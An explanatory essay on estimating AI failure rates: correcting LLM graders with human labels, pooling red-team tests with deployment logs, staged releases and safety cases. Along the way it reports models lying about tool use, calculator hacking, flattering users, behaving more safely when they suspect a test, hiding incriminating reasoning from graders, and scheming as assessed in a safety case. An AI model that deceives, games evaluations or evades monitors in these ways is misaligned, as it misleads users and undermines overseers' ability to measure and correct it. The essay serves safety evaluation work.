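Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay public conversations such as those in WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, with users who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast failure rates. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9%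 of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Some forecasts are much less accurate than the averages suggest. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a companion analysis with two more models, in which 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

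Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misleading behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in the ranking from Petri, an automated audit that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and their order is almost the same in both. This agreement may be only weak evidence that ordinary conversations predict serious misbehaviour, because Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common, minor failures may account for much of Petri's overall score too.

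### Correcting the grader

All these rates depend on a grader. The grader formula for red-team tests also applies to logs, so missed failures and false alarms pull the reported rate away from the true rate, α. A larger log makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. In one of its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced an unexpectedly poor score for hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

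The check after release does not reveal such mistakes either, because Williams and colleagues apply the same grader to the replays and the real conversations. If the grader wrongly flags translations in each set, the forecast can match the measured outcome even though both are too high.

A small random sample with human labels can correct the rate. Suppose a log contains a million responses and the grader flags 5.0% of them. People then label 2,000 responses drawn at random, with these results:

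| | Humans see a failure | Humans see no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Grader does not flag it | 11 | 1,879 | 1,890 |
| Total | 66 | 1,934 | 2,000 |

The grader flags 5.5% of the sample, and the humans find failures in 3.3% of it. The grader's rate is therefore 2.2 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this from its rate in the whole log gives

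5.0% − 2.2% = 2.8%

This is prediction-powered inference, with the grader's labels as the predictions. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is, as long as the human labels are correct and the sample is random.

With a grader this inaccurate, however, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points, the same as for the human labels alone. A tuned version gives the grader less influence. The grader flagged 5.5% of the sample but only 5.0% of the log, so the sample probably contains slightly too many failures. The tuned version lowers the human estimate of 3.3% by a fraction of that half-point difference. The fraction used is the one that minimises the variance, which is about 0.49 here.

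| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, whole log | 5.0% | 0.02 |
| Human labels alone | 3.3% | 0.40 |
| Solving the grader formula for α | 2.7% | 0.49 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.8% | 0.40 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 3.1% | 0.31 |

The grader alone has by far the smallest standard error and is the furthest from the other estimates. The tuned estimate is as precise as one from about 3,300 human labels, and a log a hundred times larger would hardly make it more precise.

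Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, solving the grader formula is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, using about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. Intervals calculated from the grader alone should have contained the true result 90% of the time, but in several comparisons they never did. The tuned intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were about a third as wide as those from the grader formula.

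At a rate of 35 per 100,000, a random sample of 2,000 would contain fewer than one failure on average. When failures are this rare, reviewers have to over-sample flagged responses, as in the earlier example of a filter for risky conversations.

The human labels also have to come from the log that the analyst wants to correct, because a grader's error rates can change with the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning, or a human reviewer who relies on it, may therefore miss more of Astra's failures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but part of that drop could come from failures that the grader missed.

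## Pooling red-team tests with deployment logs

Mixing a noisy, unbiased estimate with a precise, biased one can reduce the average error in AI safety testing, just as it can in a study of job training. But cross-validation chooses a sensible weight only if the held-out source is unbiased for the target quantity. In the job-training trial, randomisation ensured an unbiased estimate of the training's effect on the men who took part. Red-team tests and deployment logs cover different mixes of requests, so which of them is unbiased, if either is, depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

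No published study appears to have used cross-validated weights on AI safety data, so the argument rests on the method's assumptions and worked examples. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and data scientists at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Netflix, argues that organisations should validate evidence against its intended use. A model used only to screen ideas needs to separate the promising ones from the poor ones, while one used to support a launch decision needs to estimate the size of the benefits and harms accurately.

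### The effect of a safeguard

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new safeguard reduces a chatbot's failures in ordinary use. It draws 4,000 conversations at random from current traffic and randomly assigns half of them to the safeguard. Reviewers find failures in 3% of the conversations without the safeguard and 2% of those with it. The estimated effect is −1.0 percentage points, with a standard error of

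√(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 0.49 points

The developer then turns the safeguard on for everyone and compares failure rates in millions of logged conversations before and after the change. This comparison has almost no random error, but users, their requests and the system prompt may have changed at the same time.

The method fits this case well because the test conversations come from the right population and the safeguard is randomly assigned among them. Each held-out fifth of the test therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. The table uses five folds whose estimates vary by a typical amount.

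| Effect in the log, in points | Gap from the test | Weight on the log | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | −1.29 |

Each held-out estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the weight depends a lot on how the conversations are randomly split into folds. With a log effect of −2.0, the weight would be between about 0.05 and 0.63 in 90% of random splits. Using 2,000 folds, each with one conversation from each arm, gives a steadier weight of about 0.24.

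Cross-validation gives a more accurate estimate than the test alone if the log's bias is below about 1.2 standard errors of the test, which is 0.6 percentage points here. The developer therefore has to judge whether the failure rate could have moved by 0.6 points, a fifth of the original 3%, for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Drift of this size is plausible, given how much failure rates varied from week to week in the ChatGPT logs.

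The developer can mix the failure rates before and after the safeguard separately, or mix only the difference between them. Yang and colleagues suggest mixing the difference when the biases in the two rates largely cancel. Suppose the log covers a riskier group of users, with failure rates of 6% before the safeguard and 5% after it, compared with 3% and 2% in the test. Mixing the rates separately would give the log almost no weight because its rates are so far from the test's. Mixing the difference would give the log full weight because the safeguard lowers the failure rate by one percentage point in both sources.

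A better test design may improve precision as much as pooling does. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluations, in which a company runs the current and new systems on the same live inputs but shows users only the current system's responses. Suppose the developer does this with 2,000 conversations. Both versions fail in 30 of them, only the version without the safeguard fails in another 30, and only the version with it fails in 10. The estimated effect is again −1.0 points, but the standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.32. An unpaired test would need to be about two and a half times as large to match this. Cross-validation reduces the standard error this much only when the log has almost no bias. Because users never see the new system's responses, a shadow evaluation cannot show how they would react to them.

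Cross-validation also cannot detect an error that both sources share. Suppose the safeguard leaves the true failure rate at 3% but makes failures subtler. The grader catches 90% of failures without the safeguard and 60% with it, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. It reports failure rates of 2.8% and 1.9%, so the safeguard appears to cut failures by 0.9 percentage points. If the developer uses the same grader on the log, the log will show about the same effect, so cross-validation will give it a high weight. Human labels on a random sample from each arm would expose the problem.

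Even a perfect test on current traffic provides little evidence about new uses. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment that covers a coding agent's routine debugging, after which people start using the agent to migrate code. Reweighting cannot recover the effect on tasks absent from the experiment.

### The failure rate in ordinary use

Red-team prompts come from the wrong population for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of OpenAI's test prompts for hate, compared with about 0.011% of the time in production. If the test had 500 prompts, five-fold cross-validation would give the deployment log a weight of about 0.02 and produce a combined estimate of 11.5%, roughly a thousand times the production rate. With 5,000 prompts, the estimate would be closer still to 11.7%.

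Reweighting the test, as Chen and colleagues do with trials, would not solve the problem. Their method requires every kind of person to be at most some fixed number of times as common in the target population as in the trial. A set of hate prompts fails this condition because it contains no requests for recipes or tax advice, which reweighting cannot add. At most, reweighting could recover the failures that come from requests like those in the test. The two GPT-5 rates would agree if about one conversation in a thousand resembled the test prompts and the others never produced hate, since 0.1% of 11.7% is about 0.012%. But the developer would have to learn that proportion from the log.

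For a model already in use, a random sample of logged responses with human labels is therefore the better reference. The automated grader's labels on the rest of the log are then the large but possibly biased source, and the estimate does not use red-team results.

No unbiased data exist for a new model before its release. Users' first conversations with it then provide a small unbiased sample, and the forecast from deployment simulation can play the role of the observational data. Suppose reviewers had checked a random 20,000 responses soon after the release of GPT-5.4 and found failures at about the rates that Williams and colleagues eventually measured. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses.

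| Failure | Forecast | Early sample | Weight on the forecast | Combined estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 205 | 1 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35 | 0.19 | 28.7 | 35.2 |

Cross-validation keeps the good forecast and gives little weight to the bad one. The early sample contains only seven cases of calculator hacking, but seven are enough to show that a forecast of 1.7 is far too low. The benefit does not last long for a popular service, because reviewers can soon collect a much larger sample and no longer need the forecast.

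### The failure rate under determined attack

A developer may instead want to know how often a determined attacker would succeed. Ordinary logs contain little information about this because most users are not attacking the system, those who are may avoid the products that the logs cover, and a new kind of attack does not appear in the logs until somebody tries it. A low failure rate in the logs may mean only that attacks are rare. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

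Red-team tests are closer to this target, but they give unbiased estimates only for attackers like the testers. If real attackers are more skilled than the testers, every fold understates the danger, and cross-validation will favour whichever mix of tests and logs understates it to the same degree.

The folds also have to keep related prompts together. Suppose a test has 20 templates with 25 versions each and a correlation of 0.1 within templates. The variance of its failure rate is then 3.4 times what it would be for 500 independent prompts. If the analyst spreads each template evenly over five folds, every fold contains the same templates and the fold means agree too closely. Their scatter implies a variance of only 0.9 times the value for independent prompts, about a quarter of the true variance, so the other source gets too little weight. Keeping all versions of a template, or all prompts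 from an adaptive campaign, in one fold avoids this.

Sometimes a developer needs a single failure rate for all traffic, including attacks. The correct weights are then the shares of traffic, regardless of how precise the two estimates are. Suppose attackers succeed in 20% of their conversations and ordinary users see 3 failures per 100,000 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the overall rate is about 5 per 100,000. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the rate is about 23 per 100,000. The developer has to estimate the share of attacks separately, because cross-validation cannot provide it.

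### When failures are rare

Too few failures can make the method useless even with a suitable reference. Suppose a developer runs 500 test prompts in five folds of 100 and has a log with a failure rate of 3 per 100,000, or 0.003%. The table assumes that the test prompts represent the target.

| Failures in the test | Test alone | Weight on the log | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% |
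| One | 0.2% | 1 | 0.003% |
| Two, in different folds | 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.23% |
| Two, in the same fold | 0.4% | 1 | 0.003% |
| Three, in different folds | 0.6% | 0.20 | 0.48% |
| Three, in the same fold | 0.6% | 1 | 0.003% |

If the test finds no failures, all five fold means are zero, so the test appears to have no random error and the log gets no weight. The combined estimate of the failure rate is then zero, even though the log contains some failures and finding none in 500 prompts is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. If the test finds a single failure, the log's weight changes from 0 to 1 and the estimate equals the log's rate, although the test's rate is 67 times higher.

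When a test finds two failures, about one random split in five puts both in the same fold. Whether they share a fold changes the estimate by a factor of 76. Making every prompt its own fold removes the dependence on the split, so two failures always give an estimate of 0.20%. A test with no failures still gives an estimate of zero. The safeguard example avoids these problems because each of its folds contains about 20 failures.

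Safety engineers face the same difficulty with nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

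For example, suppose a developer can defend a 90% belief that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and nothing more. It wants to claim that the rate is at most 0.2%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.1% and the remaining 10% just above 0.2%. After 500 independent prompts without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰ / (0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰) = 0.94

The clean test therefore raises the confidence from 90% to 94%. Some analysts may find such results too cautious, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) replies that the method can be only as conservative as the analyst's beliefs and observations allow. A deployment log can help justify the initial 90%, but the developer then has to explain why ordinary use is relevant to the claim.

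For rare failures in ordinary use, over-sampling risky cases, with known sampling probabilities, is more promising than pooling. Williams and colleagues propose this over-sampling for future deployment simulations. Angell and colleagues find that estimates for individual prompts can help predict the average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the test set, provided the test prompts resemble them.

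### Unequal costs of error

Cross-validation minimises squared error, which penalises underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. In safety work, underestimating a danger is often worse than overestimating it. Kaur uses a loss ratio L, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.

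With L at 100 and even odds before testing, the evidence has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, 915 prompts with no failures are enough. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the developer needs 92,097 prompts with no failures.

Making underestimates count for more in the cross-validation score is an obvious remedy, but it would tend to favour whichever source looked worse, even if that source was less accurate. This is because noise in the held-out fold would no longer add the same amount, on average, to the score of every weight. Suppose the score penalises underestimating danger nine times as much per point as overestimating it. The prediction with the best average score is then the 90th percentile of the fold's possible results. In the safeguard example, that prediction is 1.4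 points more pessimistic than the true effect, solely because each fold is so noisy.

It is safer to choose the weight by squared error and account afterwards for how harmful each kind of error is. One option is to let the log move the estimate only in the pessimistic direction. In the safeguard example, a log effect of −0.6 would still replace the test's −1.0, but a log effect of −2.0 would change nothing. This rule makes the estimate too pessimistic on average, by about 0.13 points if the log is exactly right.

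A regulator may want a cautious upper limit on the danger instead of a best guess. Pooling helps much less with this, because an honest confidence interval cannot become much shorter when the bias is unknown.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness creates a bias that can change from one model to the next. Suppose two models both fail in 4% of cases when they do not suspect a test and in 1% when they do. The older model suspects a test 10% of the time and the newer one 60%. Their measured failure rates are 3.7% and 2.2%, so the newer model looks much safer although both fail 4% of the time in real use. Scaling the newer model's rate by the correction that fits the older model (4/3.7) would raise it only to 2.4%.

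Evidence from many models supports the concern. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' awareness of being tested had effects on safety-related behaviour that differed in size and direction across models. In experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that a model's ability to recognise a test can diverge substantially from its tendency to behave differently because of it, so knowing how well a model recognises tests is not enough to tell how much its behaviour changes.

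*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that control robots, illustrates a possible bias in test results. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, such tests would understate the danger in real use. But suspicion was not randomised, and the model may suspect a test mainly when the hazard is blatant, in which case it might refuse anyway. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

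More testing of the same kind would not help. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the tests together can reveal only what that strategy reveals. Cross-validation would not help either, because every fold contains the same distortion and the folds therefore agree with each other.

Developers can at least check which tests the model detects as artificial. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam outputs statements that it is in a test, during safety tests and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, so that test is the least suitable of these as a reference. The report also warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Using real traffic as the reference mostly avoids the problem of artificial tests.

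### Tests built from past failures

Developers often turn failures from their logs into new tests, as OpenAI did with Challenging Prompts. This can make a model appear to improve when nothing has changed. Suppose a log has 1,000 difficult requests, each with a 10% chance of a failure, and 99,000 easier ones, each with a 0.1% chance. The model fails on about 199 requests, which the developer makes into a test. If the same model answers them again, it will fail on only about 10, or 5%, because most of them entered the test after one unlucky response.

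The failure rate in such a test is a biased estimate of the rate in ordinary use, and the bias changes whenever the developer adds new cases or trains a model to handle the old ones. The test also shares records with the log, which violates the requirement that the two sources have independent errors. A developer can still use these tests to check whether it has fixed known problems. To estimate a rate, the developer needs a separate random sample of traffic that nobody has used for training or for choosing test cases.

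### Randomised staged release

Releasing a new model or safeguard to a small random group of users first would provide folds from the right population. Software companies have done this for years. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that compares users who have a new feature with a randomised control group, then withdraws the feature, expands it or keeps it at the current stage. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) adds a rule that uses the results so far to set the size of each stage, to reach half of all users as quickly as possible while limiting the risk of a large loss.

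Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, and the current model fails in 35 per 100,000. The developer gives a new model to a random 1% of users and compares them with a control group of the same size, so each group has about 100,000 conversations a week. If the new model fails twice as often, the groups will have about 70 and 35 failures, a difference of about 3.4 standard errors if the conversations are independent. In that week, the test would cause about 35 extra failures, compared with 3,500 if everyone had the new model.

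Pooling is useful mainly in the early stages. In the safeguard example, pooling can tolerate a bias of about 0.6 points in the log when the test has 2,000 conversations per arm. With five million per arm, it can tolerate only about 0.01 points, and the test is already so precise that the log adds little. Pooling remains useful later if reviewers can label only a few thousand conversations, however many the system handles.

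Pooling data across the stages of a rollout can make a helpful safeguard look harmful. Suppose a safeguard reduces failures from 3% to 2% in the first week, when 10% of users have it, and from 6% to 5% in a riskier second week, when half of them do. With equal traffic in both weeks, the combined failure rate is 4.5% with the safeguard and 4.1% without it, because a larger share of the conversations with the safeguard come from the riskier week. The developer should estimate the effect within each stage and then average the estimates.

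A developer may also change the system between stages. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes how companies use the early, small stages to limit damage and the 50% stage to measure the effect. If they fix faults during the early stages, the early results come from a slightly different product than the one they release.

Testing on the right users can still mislead a developer who measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please its users. Before the update, offline tests generally looked good, and small live comparisons seemed to show that users liked the new version. Held-out folds from those comparisons would have favoured the update too, because users may like being flattered.

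Staged release is also a poor way to study determined attackers. An attacker in the control group can open another account, and attackers in different groups can share prompts that work. If a failure could be catastrophic, releasing the system to even 1% of users may be unacceptable, so the developer has to rely on tests that keep it away from the public.

### Pooling or reporting separately

A developer can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, instead of combining the evidence into one number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists test results and data from real operation among its families of evidence. It links each piece of evidence to a particular claim with an explicit argument.

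Reporting red-team and deployment results separately prevents good results in one setting from hiding bad results in the other. Suppose a developer requires fewer than 10 failures per 100,000 conversations in ordinary use and an attack success rate below 5%. If the log shows 3 failures per 100,000 and attackers succeed 20% of the time, the system meets the first requirement and fails the second. A weighted average of the two rates would not show whether the system met either requirement.

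A review of a real safety case suggests that the choice of weights is often a minor problem. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company said the model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances. It cited tests in which the model did not show enough of these abilities.

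*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. For each claim in the safety case, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They decided against expressing the answers as likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes concerned "construct validity and transfer to deployment rather than precise aggregation".

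The reviewers used verbal categories instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. Their conclusions about situational awareness showed the same difference, which a single score for each ability would have hidden.

A weakness of separate reporting is that whoever decides whether to release the system, given five separate results, will combine them informally, with weights that nobody else can inspect. Existing methods offer limited help. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found doing so valuable but the results not directly useful. Kaur suggests that a safety case should never claim more confidence than its combined evidence can support, but has not worked out how to combine the sources and doubts whether the idea would work for real safety cases.

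A reasonable compromise is to pool only when both sources estimate the same quantity and one of them is unbiased for it, as in the safeguard example. Results that don't meet both conditions belong under separate claims. When the developer does pool, it can publish both estimates, the gap between them and the weight used to combine them, so that readers can see how much the log changed the result.

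Many disagreements would remain even with perfect estimates. The reviewers of the DeepMind case questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any deception. If they are right, even an exact measurement of the model's stealth could not show that the model was unable to cause severe harm.
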